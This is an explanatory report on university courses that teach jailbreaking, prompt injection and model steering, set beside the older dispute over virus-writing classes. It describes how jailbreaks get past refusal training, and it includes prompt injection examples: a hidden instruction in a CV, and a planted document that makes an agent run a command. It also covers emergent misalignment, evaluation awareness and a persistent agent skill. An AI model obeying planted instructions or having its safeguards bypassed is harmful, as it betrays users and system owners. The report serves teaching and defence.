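# Teaching Jailbreaking and Model Steering in Universities: Misuse Risks and Safeguards

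## What jailbreaking and steering are

Jailbreaking and steering are two ways of making an AI language model behave differently from how its developer set it up to behave. Jailbreaking does this through the text that someone types. Steering changes some of the numbers the model computes while it runs, so it requires access to those numbers. Researchers use both to learn how models work and where their safeguards fail, and some universities now have students practise them in class. Teaching them is disputed because people who want a model's help in doing harm also use jailbreaks.

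### How a model comes to refuse

A language model is a program that takes a text, split into words or parts of words called tokens, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software around the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice of token is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

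The model's parameters, also called weights, are numbers learned during training that stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a text, so they change with the text.

Developers first train a language model only to predict the next token in a large body of text, much of it from the internet, adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a model at this stage with one that has had further training. Given "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and 2009 beginning on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, the model with further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

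NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual steps in that further training in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. Developers first train the model on a small set of ideal answers. People then compare answers and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers highly. The model learns to refuse at this stage, because if the people comparing answers prefer a polite "no" to instructions for a bomb, training makes a refusal the likely continuation of a request for those instructions.

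Safety training makes refusal likely, but it doesn't add a separate part that, like a lock, stays shut without a key. The model refuses because words of refusal are probable after that particular text, and different text can make other words more probable. Much of what the model learned before safety training remains in its parameters, and NIST describes attackers who try to recover abilities that the training had curbed.

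Even without a jailbreak, a model can refuse a harmful request on one try and comply on another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four small models, twenty times each, changing only the temperature and the random seed. Another AI model sorted the answers into refusal, partial help and compliance. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests got more than one kind of answer. Not all of this variation is alarming. Answers to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than the rest, answers about self-harm hardly varied, and some of the variation came from the AI judge. The models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the figures don't carry over to the leading models.

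Developers respond to jailbreaks partly with adversarial training, in which they build or collect attacks and train the model to handle them properly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call the result a "cat and mouse" game, because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, and attackers keep finding new ones. Developers also put safeguards around the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs. Refusals in a commercial product therefore come from both a tendency the model learned in training and the safeguards around it.

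### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and red teaming

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is a user with ordinary access to the model, who doesn't need to break into a computer. NIST calls the aim "misuse enablement", which means getting around the restrictions that a system's owner has put on its use.

How hard jailbreaking is depends on the model and the attacker, so there is no single answer to whether a student can jailbreak a leading model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards and helps developers improve them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested, though the search was taking experts longer for some models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*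 (July 2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI compared four leading models under identical automated attacks. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between them, and two of the four resisted every attack FAR.AI ran. The two results are compatible because FAR.AI's main figures assume a low-effort attacker with a toolkit, while AISI's come from specialists.

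In prompt injection the attacker is typically someone other than the user. Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, which the model then obeys as if it were an instruction. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the case of a recruiter who has a model score CVs, and of a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The candidate has no access to the recruiter's system. The recruiter is the user here, and also the victim. (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and has a "direct" kind as well, in which users themselves override an application's instructions. The plain term will mean planted text from here on.)

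Prompt injection resembles an older flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command in the database behind it. Programmers fixed this by making the database keep commands and data separate. A language model has no such separation because, as David C puts it, "there is only ever 'next token'". He concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and that builders should limit what a system can do once someone has fooled it.

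Red teaming means looking for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with the owner's permission. A red team may use jailbreaks, prompt injection or any other technique that its agreement with the owner covers. The same prompt could therefore be red teaming when one person sends it and an unauthorized attack when another does. NIST defines red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and doesn't mention permission, but permission is what matters most for a university. A teacher's permission to attack a commercial chatbot for homework doesn't replace the owner's.

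### Steering

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. The parameters stay as they were, and so does the text that the user typed. A model works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers on to the next. In the account that *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) gives, the person steering adds another list of numbers to the one passing through a chosen layer, and the remaining layers process the altered list. Out comes a different set of probabilities for the next token. In symbols:

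h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction (a list of the same length as h), α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the next layer receives.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the usual way to find v. Researchers collect two sets of texts, one with the feature of interest and one without, and run both through the model. They then average the activations for each set and subtract one average from the other. This tends to cancel what the two sets have in common, leaving a vector that points from one kind of text towards the other.

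Take tone, and pretend that an activation has two numbers, where a real one has thousands. Suppose that formal texts average (2, 1) and casual texts average (0, 2). Then

v = (2, 1) − (0, 2) = (2, −1).

Now the model is partway through a sentence, and its activation is h = (1, 1). With α = 0.5,

h' = (1, 1) + 0.5 × (2, −1) = (2, 0.5).

The activation has moved in the formal direction, so the next words should be more formal. With α = −0.5, the same v gives (0, 1.5), which is near the casual average. With α = 0, nothing changes. With α = 5, the result is (11, −4), which is far from both kinds of text. Raising α doesn't always increase the effect. Lambert notes that nobody has established how far one can raise it, and that some research finds the effect shrinking again at high values. Researchers often scale v to length one first so that α alone sets the size of the change. *Compositional Multilingual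 and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) does this in experiments that combine a direction for the language of an answer with directions for its manner.

Researchers assume that arithmetic this simple works because models represent many traits, such as truthfulness and sentiment, as directions of this kind. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering doesn't always work, but it appeals to researchers because it usually needs less data than retraining, leaves the parameters unchanged and takes little compute to run.

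Researchers can use steering to test explanations of a model's behavior. If a direction is active whenever a model goes wrong, that is only a correlation, so they add the direction to test whether it causes the error. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed the direction separating the test items it labelled "derail" from the others, then added it at different strengths (α) while the model wrote. The model always picked the most probable token, which removed chance, so any difference between outputs came from α. The run with α = 0 was the control.

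Other steering work is closer to safety. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies steering to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with its user too readily, and finds that ready-made directions for personality traits work about as well as directions made specifically for sycophancy. Lambert describes an experiment on long conversations with users in distress, where a model can drift from its normal assistant character and begin to encourage isolation or worse. Researchers limited how far the model's activations could move away from that character, and harmful replies fell with little loss of ability.

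Researchers also use steering to test whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studies models that may recognise a test without mentioning it. In that study, steering worked less well than stating in the instructions whether this was an evaluation. A model can also learn to detect steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a direction to their activations, and the best detected 95.5 per cent of cases with no false alarms. Testers therefore can't assume that a model won't detect steering.

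Altering a model's internals can also weaken its refusals, if the model is one whose parameters anyone can download.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A hosted model is available only through its provider's service, where the provider can log and block use. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Who can respond to misuse depends on which kind of model is involved.

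When a student tries a jailbreak on a hosted model, the attempt runs on the provider's computers. The provider can log it, block the answer, close the account, and later add a filter or train the model against that attack, and the fix reaches every user at once. An attempt on an open-weight model may run on a laptop without the developer ever learning of it. The developer can release a fixed version but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, can't make people adopt it or recall existing copies. Websites that distribute models can remove harmful versions, though this stops casual users better than determined ones. Logging and blocking are still possible with an open-weight model, but they are the responsibility of whoever runs the machine, which in a course could be the university.

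A class on steering needs a model with open weights, because users of a hosted model can ordinarily only send and receive text and have no access to its activations. Bengio and colleagues say the main benefit of open weights is that researchers without large budgets can study and test models themselves. The same access makes safeguards easier to remove. In February 2026, they estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent tests, but a model small enough to run on a student's laptop is much weaker than either.

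### Dual use and the dispute over teaching

Knowledge and tools are dual-use when they can serve both protection and harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological attack, whose answer could be used for education, defence or an attack. Jailbreaks are strongly dual-use because developers need working attacks to train against. Once someone reports a harmful prompt, developers can use it to fix the model.

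Attack-based teaching has students carry out attacks themselves, while defence-based teaching covers only protective measures. The dispute is over attack-based teaching, which critics say spreads a means of harm. Their concern has some basis, because courses are supposed to build expertise, and FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that real expertise in jailbreaking increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. But FAR.AI also traced the building blocks of some successful attacks to public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in 15 minutes without taking a course. The objection therefore has to be about added misuse, meaning misuse that would not have happened without the course.

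Supporters of these courses argue that they train the people who prevent harm. David C calls developers' awareness of prompt injection a key first step against it, and reports that many security professionals experienced in web applications misunderstand it. Vassilev, presenting the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, listed help with university curricula among its benefits. Neither says that students should attack anything, and a developer can become aware of prompt injection in a lecture. Defenders of attack-based teaching need the stronger claim that people who have broken a system themselves later build and guard systems better than people who have only heard how it is done.

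## What students do in university courses on attacking AI

Several universities have published exercises in which students attack AI systems. In one, students argue with a grading chatbot, and in another they retrain a model until it misbehaves. The exercises differ in what students attack, what counts as success and what students have at the end.

### Hack Your Grade at Duke

Brinnae Bent teaches AI and cybersecurity at Duke University. For an assignment called Hack Your Grade, Bent built a chatbot with instructions not to give A's, and students have to get an A out of it. The chatbot's final grade is the student's real grade for the assignment. In an interview in OpenAI's education newsletter, Bent describes a student who asks for an A, gets a 75, pushes again and gets a 78.

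Some students persisted, or told the chatbot how much work they had done. Others tried more technical ways to override its instructions. Bent calls these prompt injection, using the term broadly to include a user's own messages.

This is not quite jailbreaking, because the rule against A's comes from Bent's instructions to GPT-4o mini, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, not from OpenAI's training. Students who get an A learn that written instructions are weak protection, a useful lesson for anyone who will build such systems. The exercise teaches them less about getting dangerous information out of a model, although some of the same persuasion may work there too.

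The grade depends on whether the attack works, and since a model's answers are usually partly random, two students with the same idea could get different grades. Students told Bent that the assignment was fun and helped them think like hackers. Bent offers no other evidence of what they learned, and the company whose model the students were attacking made the account public.

### Small applications at Portland State

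The course at Portland State University requires more programming. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes the version offered in spring and fall 2024. Students build small applications around a language model, break them, and then use models for security work such as analysing malicious code.

In one exercise, students work with an agent, a model that repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. The agent answers plain-English questions about a database and can run any database command, so a hostile user can have it delete the data, either by asking directly or by SQL injection. Students then work with a second version that can do only one kind of lookup and accepts only usernames made of letters and digits. Both attacks fail against it. The model is no harder to fool than before, but a user who fools it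 can do much less. David C recommends restricting the agent in this way as the remedy for prompt injection.

In a later exercise, students carry out a complete prompt injection attack on an agent that has one tool for searching a set of documents and another for running commands on a computer. The attacker plants an instruction in a document about a Pokémon. When a user asks an innocent question about the Pokémon, the agent retrieves the document, treats the planted text as a step in its own work and runs the command. In the published example, the command fetches Portland State's home page, which shows students that the attack worked without doing any harm. Students can also see that it worked because the programmer checked neither the search results nor the input to the command tool.

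Students also practise on web exercises hosted by PortSwigger, a security company, and on custom exercises in which they jailbreak an application or get it to reveal its hidden instructions.

The attacks on these mock applications are probably not the most hazardous thing in the course. Near the end, students have models write phishing messages for four scenarios, then test whether other models can detect them. They invent social-media profiles and fake news. In a final coding exercise they use an AI programming tool to build, in four or five prompts, a disguised program that encrypts files and uploads them to a server. A phishing message or a program of that kind could work outside the classroom, and the student who made it attacked no AI system at all. (There is defensive work here too: students experiment with chatbots that keep online fraudsters talking, and so away from real victims.)

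Feng and Baker-Robinson chose tasks with known answers for much of this security work, because models often give plausible wrong answers and students need a way to catch them. They believe that breaking vulnerable applications gives students a deeper awareness of security. They report no measurements of this, but they have published the slides, exercises, code and recorded lectures, so another university could run the course and test it.

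### Judging add-ons for AI agents

Students can learn where an AI system is open to abuse without attacking anything. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) describes a classroom activity at the University of Washington Tacoma in which students decide whether to install add-ons for an AI agent. The add-ons, called skills, are small folders containing instructions in ordinary language, some settings and sometimes a short program. A skill stays active until the user removes it, and an agent may act on the same instructions differently each time. Installing one therefore gives the agent a standing permission with vague limits.

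The students got three useful skills for an AI agent, each with one power that a cautious user might not want to grant. One saves reminders about assignments in its own instruction file, where the agent can later treat them as instructions. Another lets the agent do routine maintenance without asking before each action. The third keeps the agent running after the user's session has ended. The program in each skill's folder is harmless, and Wen and colleagues saw students read only the code and conclude that the skill was safe.

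For each skill, the students first wrote down whether they would approve it, reject it or require changes. Then they ran a security scanner and revised their answer. Wen and colleagues chose this order so that students would not leave the decision to the scanner, but it worked only in part. Some students used the scanner's finding to question their first view, while others just reported the finding. In a good answer, the student weighs the skill's usefulness against its risk and might, for example, accept the reminder skill on condition that it keeps its notes in a separate file.

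Wen and colleagues ran the activity in spring 2026 with 12 undergraduates and 10 graduate students, and 11 of the 22 answered questions before and after it. On a scale of one to five, their average confidence that they could audit a skill rose from 2.7 to 4.2, and their confidence in deciding what should happen before someone installs one rose from 3.3 to 4.4. These ratings are weak evidence of learning, because people tend to feel more capable after a class whether or not they are. Wen and colleagues also describe the result as confidence rather than learning.

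In written answers before the class, only one of the 11 students mentioned reading a skill's instructions, and seven said they would rely on other people's judgment, such as reviews or the skill's origin. Afterwards, six said that an auditor has to check how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. But Wen and colleagues didn't collect the students' worksheets, which would have shown whether their decisions improved. They also had no comparison class that attacked an agent, so the results don't show whether attacking teaches this more effectively.

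### Harvard's CS 2881R

Harvard's CS 2881R, a graduate course on AI safety, has the fullest public record of any course that includes jailbreaking. The computer scientist Boaz Barak first taught it in fall 2025. He also works at OpenAI, which the course page discloses as a possible conflict of interest.

Applicants to the course described in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) had to complete an assignment called Homework Zero. Barak asked them to reproduce a variant of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Applicants received code and instructions, and Barak offered to refund up to $40 of their computing costs. Students who succeeded saw the effect first-hand and produced a model that misbehaves.

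*Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* is an account by Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant. The interest form drew 274 people. Staff chose among applicants based on their homework, interest and background, and fewer than 70 took the course. Rinberg doubts that it would have gone as well with undergraduates, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with loose instructions.

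In Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025), a few students ran a small experiment related to the lecture nearly every week and presented it to the class. The syllabus describes the plans for these experiments. For the September session on jailbreaks and prompt injection, which had two guest lecturers from the AI company Anthropic, a red team would collect jailbreaks. A blue team would study a possible defence by examining how a model's responses changed with the amount of effort it put into reasoning. For an October session on content policies, the suggested experiment was a comparison of open and closed models, perhaps with jailbreaks.

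These experiments involve real models, and a jailbreak that works on a real model may work for anyone who learns of it. The syllabus has policies on attendance, laptops, recordings and students' use of AI in their own work, but none on which systems students may attack or what they should do with a successful jailbreak. The staff may have given students such rules in class.

While the course was still running, Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that the experiments were working well. Rinberg agreed that they were a good idea but thought they needed more guidance and some credit towards the grade. For the graded work, students reproduced one of five published safety results with a small variation, then wrote a research paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One of the final projects listed on Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025) studied how one model can pass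 a hidden trait to another through seemingly unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. The example trait was a fondness for owls, which is harmless and so lets researchers study the mechanism safely.

The staff put the papers and posters online and encouraged students to write about their work on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, where 11 posts appeared. Rinberg thought the publicity helped students find further work in the field. This practice also makes whatever students discover likely to become public. That is good for research, but publishing a jailbreak that still worked would need more thought.

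In the official evaluation by Harvard (2025), 35 students rated the course 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the department. They rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average. One student complained that the course treated the industry's safety research "as gospel", and that recording almost every meeting kept discussion from becoming controversial. In a separate survey with 21 responses, some students reported more interest in safety research, and others said the course had confirmed an existing interest. Neither survey measured what students could do by the end of the course.

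The 2026 edition again has an entry assignment and includes a session on cyber capabilities and another on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

### Steering and other work on model internals

Steering appears much less often in published coursework than jailbreaking does. Harvard's 2025 session on interpretability covered activations and a technique for breaking them down into interpretable parts. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spoke to the class remotely. The syllabus left that week's experiment open, but Rinberg noticed that students were drawn to projects on "flashy" lecture topics, such as persona vectors. These are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and researchers use them in steering.

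*AI Interpretability* (2026), a graduate reading group at the University of California, Berkeley, planned nine of its fifteen weeks around what researchers can do with real models and what they can conclude about causes. Steering experiments directly address the question about causes. But a reading group's schedule gives little information about the hands-on work its members do, and even less about rules for using what they make.

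Homework Zero is the closest thing to a published assignment on altering a model. It changes the model's parameters and produces a file that a student can keep, copy or post online, whereas a steered model returns to normal as soon as the steering stops. Retraining in class is therefore probably a greater safety concern for universities than steering.

### How fast such teaching is growing

American colleges are quickly adding courses on AI security. Eric Geller surveyed them for the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. His article, *As frontier models go rogue, colleges beef up AI cybersecurity education* (2026), describes undergraduate and graduate classes and professional certificates "sprouting up all over the country". According to Geller, student interest in AI safety is surging, and recent incidents in which AI models hacked systems on their own have made the need for these courses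 clearer.

It's harder to say how many of these students attack anything. Enrolment figures mostly cover much broader programmes. TechSpot's *Move over, computer science*, citing the *New York Times*, reports more than 3,000 students in a new college of AI and cybersecurity at the University of South Florida. Course titles don't show whether students carry out attacks either. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025) began with the basics of deep learning and prompt writing, which students need whether or not they go on to attack a model. Harvard's 274 expressions of interest are a better sign of demand for a course that includes jailbreaking, but they come from one famous university and a course with well-known guest speakers.

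Many colleges couldn't offer a course like Harvard's. Many smaller schools lack the staff, money or technical infrastructure to teach advanced subjects such as attacks on machine-learning systems, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Adapting CyberCorps SFS to AI Threats Is Key for the Future* (2026). Hack Your Grade needs little of this, since Bent describes it as a simple app whose most important part was the wording of the chatbot's instructions. If teaching spreads beyond the richer universities, exercises like it may well spread first.

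### What could escape from each exercise

The exercises can be ranked by what would spread beyond the course if a student misused one or made a mistake. The lowest level uses a harmless target, followed by a mock application, a hosted commercial model, and an open-weight model that the student can alter. At each level, at least one university has published an exercise or a plan for one.

| What students work on | What could escape | Published exercise | Published results |
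|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless target | The technique | Hack Your Grade | Students' comments, relayed by the teacher |
| Mock application | Techniques that also work on carelessly built real applications | Portland State's attack exercises; Tacoma's agent-skills activity | None in the Portland State paper; confidence ratings and written answers from 11 students at Tacoma |
| Hosted commercial model | Harmful answers, and jailbreaks that work until the provider blocks them | Harvard's plans for jailbreaking experiments | Ratings of the whole course |
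| Open-weight model that students alter | A changed model that nobody can recall | Harvard's Homework Zero | Ratings of the whole course |

Some exercises are hard to classify. Hack Your Grade runs on a hosted commercial model, but it belongs with the harmless targets because the worst a student can get from it is an undeserved A. Harvard's jailbreaking plan doesn't name the models, which matters because no provider could block an attack on an open-weight one. Homework Zero belongs in the last row because students retrain a model. In Harvard's evaluation, students named experience with open models and with this kind of training as useful preparation.

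Besides mock applications and commercial products, students can attack a real system with its owner's permission, which is red teaming in the full sense. *Students as Cyber Guardians*, a conference session listed by UC Riverside, describes an example from a student cybersecurity club rather than a course. The club tests its own institution's AI tool before release, including by jailbreaking it. The students work on a separate copy of the system and report flaws to people who can fix them.

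The table's order reflects how much control anyone keeps over the result, not how much damage the result could do. A small model that gives bad advice after a homework exercise can't be recalled, but it may be of little use to a criminal. A universal jailbreak for a leading hosted model could do far more harm in the days before the provider blocks it. The table omits Portland State's file-encrypting program because students in that exercise use AI as a tool rather than attack it. A university that judged its courses only by which model students attack would miss that exercise.

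There is little evidence at any level about what students learn, and the same is true outside AI. Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 review of American cybersecurity education, which found that the field concentrates on content and tools and seldom evaluates its teaching methods rigorously. There is even less evidence about what students do with their training. The Harvard surveys recorded some students' plans, mostly for research or further study, but students who intended to misuse a jailbreak would be unlikely to say so on a course evaluation. None of the four universities' accounts includes a follow-up on how students used what they had learned.

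## The dispute over university courses in writing viruses

University courses in writing computer viruses are about twenty years older than courses in jailbreaking, so any harm from them has had more time to appear. The University of Calgary in Canada announced the best known of these courses in May 2003. Its students would write malware (software made to do harm), including viruses, which copy themselves into other programs; worms, which spread across networks by themselves; and Trojan horses, which are disguised as useful programs.

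### Calgary's case for the course

The university expected 16 students, all fourth-year undergraduates, according to IT World Canada. They would study law and ethics as well as programming. Edmonton Journal's *Viruses 101* (2003) reported that they would write their own versions of ILOVEYOU and Bugbear, which had recently spread around the world by email. The university called the course the first of its kind in Canada, but there may have been earlier ones elsewhere. A reader commenting on *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (2007), a post by the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier, remembered a class at the University of Florida in about 1995 in which students had to write a virus and would fail if it turned up outside the class.

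John Aycock, who devised and taught the Calgary course, said that people who want to build defences must first know "how malicious software works and the mindset of its creators". *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* (Fisher, 2003) also quotes his comparison with medical researchers, who had to understand the SARS virus before looking for a cure. An employee of the antivirus company Sophos replied that nobody fights smallpox by creating a deadlier strain. The two disagreed about whether understanding a virus requires making one.

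Aycock thought, at least, that a professional who can stop viruses must be able to write one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003), a hostile notice in the antivirus industry's trade journal, quotes him calling this "a necessary step". But someone may be able to write a virus without ever having written one. Ford and Allen made this point in *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008), drawing on a malware course they taught at the Florida Institute of Technology in which students wrote no malware.

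Aycock's argument also depended on the claim that students learn best by doing, which he made when he announced a second course in 2005. He told a reporter for TechNewsWorld's *Malware 101* that nobody learns the violin by talking about it. The claim about learning by doing could be tested, but three years later Ford and Allen knew of no study that had tried to measure how well any method of teaching malware worked.

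### Objections and replies

Jan Hruska, the chief executive of Sophos, said that with 80,000 viruses in existence there was no excuse for teaching students to create more. The Anti-Virus Information Exchange Network (AVIEN), a group mainly of professionals who protected large numbers of computers, put the figure at over 70,000 and drew the same conclusion, arguing that students could take apart existing viruses instead.

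The plan for the course answered this objection fairly well as far as danger was concerned, because students would work in a locked laboratory with no outside connection, and a virus that never leaves the room gives antivirus companies no extra work. The objection was harder to answer as a point about learning. One reader of Virus Bulletin tried, arguing that most antivirus software recognised only viruses that someone had already analysed, and that writing new ones was probably the easiest way to learn to protect against them. AVIEN's members replied to that too, in the statement that appears in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*. They suggested safe programs that demonstrate how an infection begins but leave out the part that reproduces, so that a student could explore a new method of attack without making a virus. This was the best idea in the dispute,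 but Calgary said little about it when publicly defending the course.

The antivirus firms also denied that people needed to know how to write a virus to stop one. Rob Slade, a security author in Vancouver, told ITBusiness.ca that students would concentrate on the approaches they had tried and overlook thousands of others. He repeated another security expert's comparison, that pouring sugar into a gas tank teaches you nothing about how cars work. Graham Cluley of Sophos said that none of his staff had ever needed to write a virus.

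Keith Rhodes, chief technologist of the US General Accounting Office, which tested the network security of 24 government agencies and departments, took the other side. In Gaudin's *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate* (2003), he said that some people hire a professional burglar to check their house because a burglar notices things the owner would miss. Rhodes wanted the course to teach right and wrong along with the technique, and he thought taking viruses apart would be useful too. Cluley's evidence shows that people can become competent defenders without writing a virus, which refutes the university's stronger statements, but it doesn't show that writing one is useless.

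Sophos and another antivirus company, Trend Micro, said they would not hire anyone who had taken the course. Robert Vibert, AVIEN's spokesman, expected most other corporations to be uneasy as well. Students had to consider the effect on their job prospects, but the companies' decisions were not evidence of what the students could do. At least one graduate found security work anyway. Reg Sawilla, who had joined a research agency of Canada's defence department, told Gaudiano (2006), in *Controversial course teaches spyware writing*, that the malware he wrote in class helped him judge whether the solutions he proposed there were effective.

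Vibert's most serious objection was that a student could learn the method in the laboratory and write a slightly different virus at home. No laboratory can prevent that, as Aycock and Barker (2004) admitted in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory*. Calgary relied instead on a signed legal agreement and on teaching law and ethics before students got access to the machines. A university spokesman, Dan Seneker, added that nobody would spend $40,000 on a degree and wait years for one course to become a criminal. His argument is convincing about people who already mean harm when they enrol, but it does not apply to a student who enrols honestly and is tempted later.

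The critics weakened their own warning by stressing that virus writing was easy. In AVIEN's second statement, *Virus Writing Serves No Educational Purpose* (Help Net Security), its members said that virus writing "merely reflects rudimentary programming ability". If so, fourth-year students could already do it, and the course added little to their ability to cause harm, though it might still have wasted their time. Calgary's supporters weakened their case for the course's educational value by stressing that anyone could find virus-writing tools, which made the exercise look less special.

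AVIEN's remaining objection was that a publicly funded university now seemed to agree with virus writers, who had long defended their work as research. This objection applied even if no student misbehaved. Nobody could easily prove or disprove that the university's apparent support had an effect, but Ford and Allen still took the worry seriously in 2008. They also thought that loud complaints gave the courses more attention than they deserved.

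More than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. Calgary refused to drop it, and Aycock taught it that autumn.

### Later courses in Canada and the United States

In 2005 Aycock added a course on spam and spyware, again with no more than 16 students. Aycock's *Teaching Spam and Spyware at the University of C@1g4ry* describes how he paired the assignments. Students first wrote spyware that captured the password to a fictitious bank, then exchanged programs and wrote software to find and remove each other's spyware. Next they wrote a program for sending bulk email, then a filter to catch spam.

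Aycock also answered the charge that such teaching was dangerous more sharply than the university had in 2003. He wrote that a would-be spammer did not need four years at university when "four minutes with a web search engine" would turn up plenty of bulk-mailing software. The course offered organised knowledge of the whole subject, including the defences, which was much harder to find.

EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* describes a warmer response than in 2003. The chief executive of SurfControl, a filtering company, said he would rather hire an engineer who had already studied spam and spyware. The founder of Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, didn't expect the course to produce new ones. Pete Simpson of the security company Clearswift disagreed, saying that spam and spyware could become "a very lucrative sideline for a student". Money had played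 little part in the 2003 dispute.

The warm reception may partly reflect whom the reporters called. SurfControl and Spamhaus fought spam, while the loudest critics in 2003 had been antivirus companies. In 2006, representatives of two such companies, McAfee and Sophos, were still vowing never to hire Aycock's students.

Sam Bowne, who taught at the City College of San Francisco, came back from a hackers' conference in 2006 wanting to teach the subject to ordinary students. Eighty signed up for his class, Ethical Hacking and Network Defense, which was about breaking into computers and networks. Forty passed, which The Register's *Teaching hacking helps students, professors say* describes as typical of a community college. Bowne reported "no real problems", but added that his students were in their thirties and forties, had children, and wanted to get better at their jobs. A security analyst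 at the University of Texas at San Antonio thought younger students would be harder to teach safely because they were more likely to put curiosity ahead of the law.

George Ledin of Sonoma State University in California was more combative. In an essay that Schneier quotes, Ledin argued that computer science students must program their own viruses and worms, because "Reading a book is not enough." He taught the subject in spring 2007. Schneier approved, and reported that no malware had escaped. But he also reported that no student had written a virus for a class project, so the lack of escapes that term doesn't show whether writing viruses is safe.

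By 2008 the students were making malware. *This Bug Man Is a Pest* (Kushner, 2008) describes one student running a program that secretly recorded every keystroke on his machine, and another flooding a bulletin board with messages from fake users. Ledin used such exercises to attack the antivirus industry, asking what customers were paying for if students could beat its products. Critics compared him with A.Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to North Korea. Ledin preferred a comparison with cryptography, which America's National Security Agency had once largely controlled and which improved greatly after universities and companies joined in.

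He also denied that he was arming anyone. "The virus writers don't need me", he said in Patrizio's *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* (2008), adding that they wouldn't be taking his course. Joe Telafici of McAfee also played down the danger. He complained that the exercise proved nothing, since everyone knew that a new program could get past a scanner that looked for old ones.

### The German courses

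German universities taught attacks before Calgary did. *Angewandte Informationssicherheit* (2000), by Schumacher, Moschgath and Roedig, describes a practical hacking course for universities. Two of the three worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt, which still runs a Hacker Contest. *Hacker Contest Winter Semester 2024/2025* (2025), by the security company usd, reports that 27 students in nine teams learned both to exploit weaknesses and to report the ones they found.

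*An Offensive Approach to Teaching Information Security* (Dornseif, Gärtner and colleagues, 2005), a report on a summer school at Aachen in Germany, said that university security courses were often too theoretical or out of date. *Is Teaching Hacking in Academia Ethical?*, by Gröbert, Kornau and Pimenidis, describes how two universities responded. At Aachen, students attacked a network of simulated computers. Once a year they also tried to fool a real person, chosen for a sense of humour, by posing as the teacher in messages. The organisers explained the exercise to that person afterwards.

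Bochum began its course in 2007. It went further than Calgary's with one project, in which students formed small imaginary crime syndicates, with roles modelled on how real gangs earn money, and wrote Windows worms they could manage from a central point.

Gröbert and colleagues admit that the potential for abuse is "non-negligible", and that nobody had yet shown empirically that students who learn to attack become better defenders. They still judge misuse unlikely, partly because of a psychological theory in which about a quarter of people reach an advanced stage of moral reasoning. They suppose that most students will reach this stage because students are brighter than average. This is a poor argument, since clever people commit computer crimes too.

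Supporters of the courses have a better argument about security itself. Nobody can prove that a large computer system is secure, because every proof rests on assumptions about hardware and people that may be false. A successful attack does prove that a system is insecure, so someone has to know how to attack. This gives universities a reason to teach some security students how to do it, though not necessarily all of them.

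### Whether anyone was harmed

Nobody appears to have traced any harm to these courses. Ford and Allen wrote in 2008 that there seemed to have been "no immediate damage" from Aycock's classes or any of his students. Their statement is more credible because they opposed writing malware in class and said so in the same article. Aycock said in 2006 that he knew of no student who had misused the training. For the other courses, the only evidence that no harm resulted is usually a statement from the teacher or a supporter.

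The clean record is much more reassuring about accidents than about what graduates did later. A worm that escaped from a university and spread widely would have been hard to hide, especially with antivirus companies watching for it. But malware authors seldom identify themselves, and none of these teachers published a follow-up on former students.

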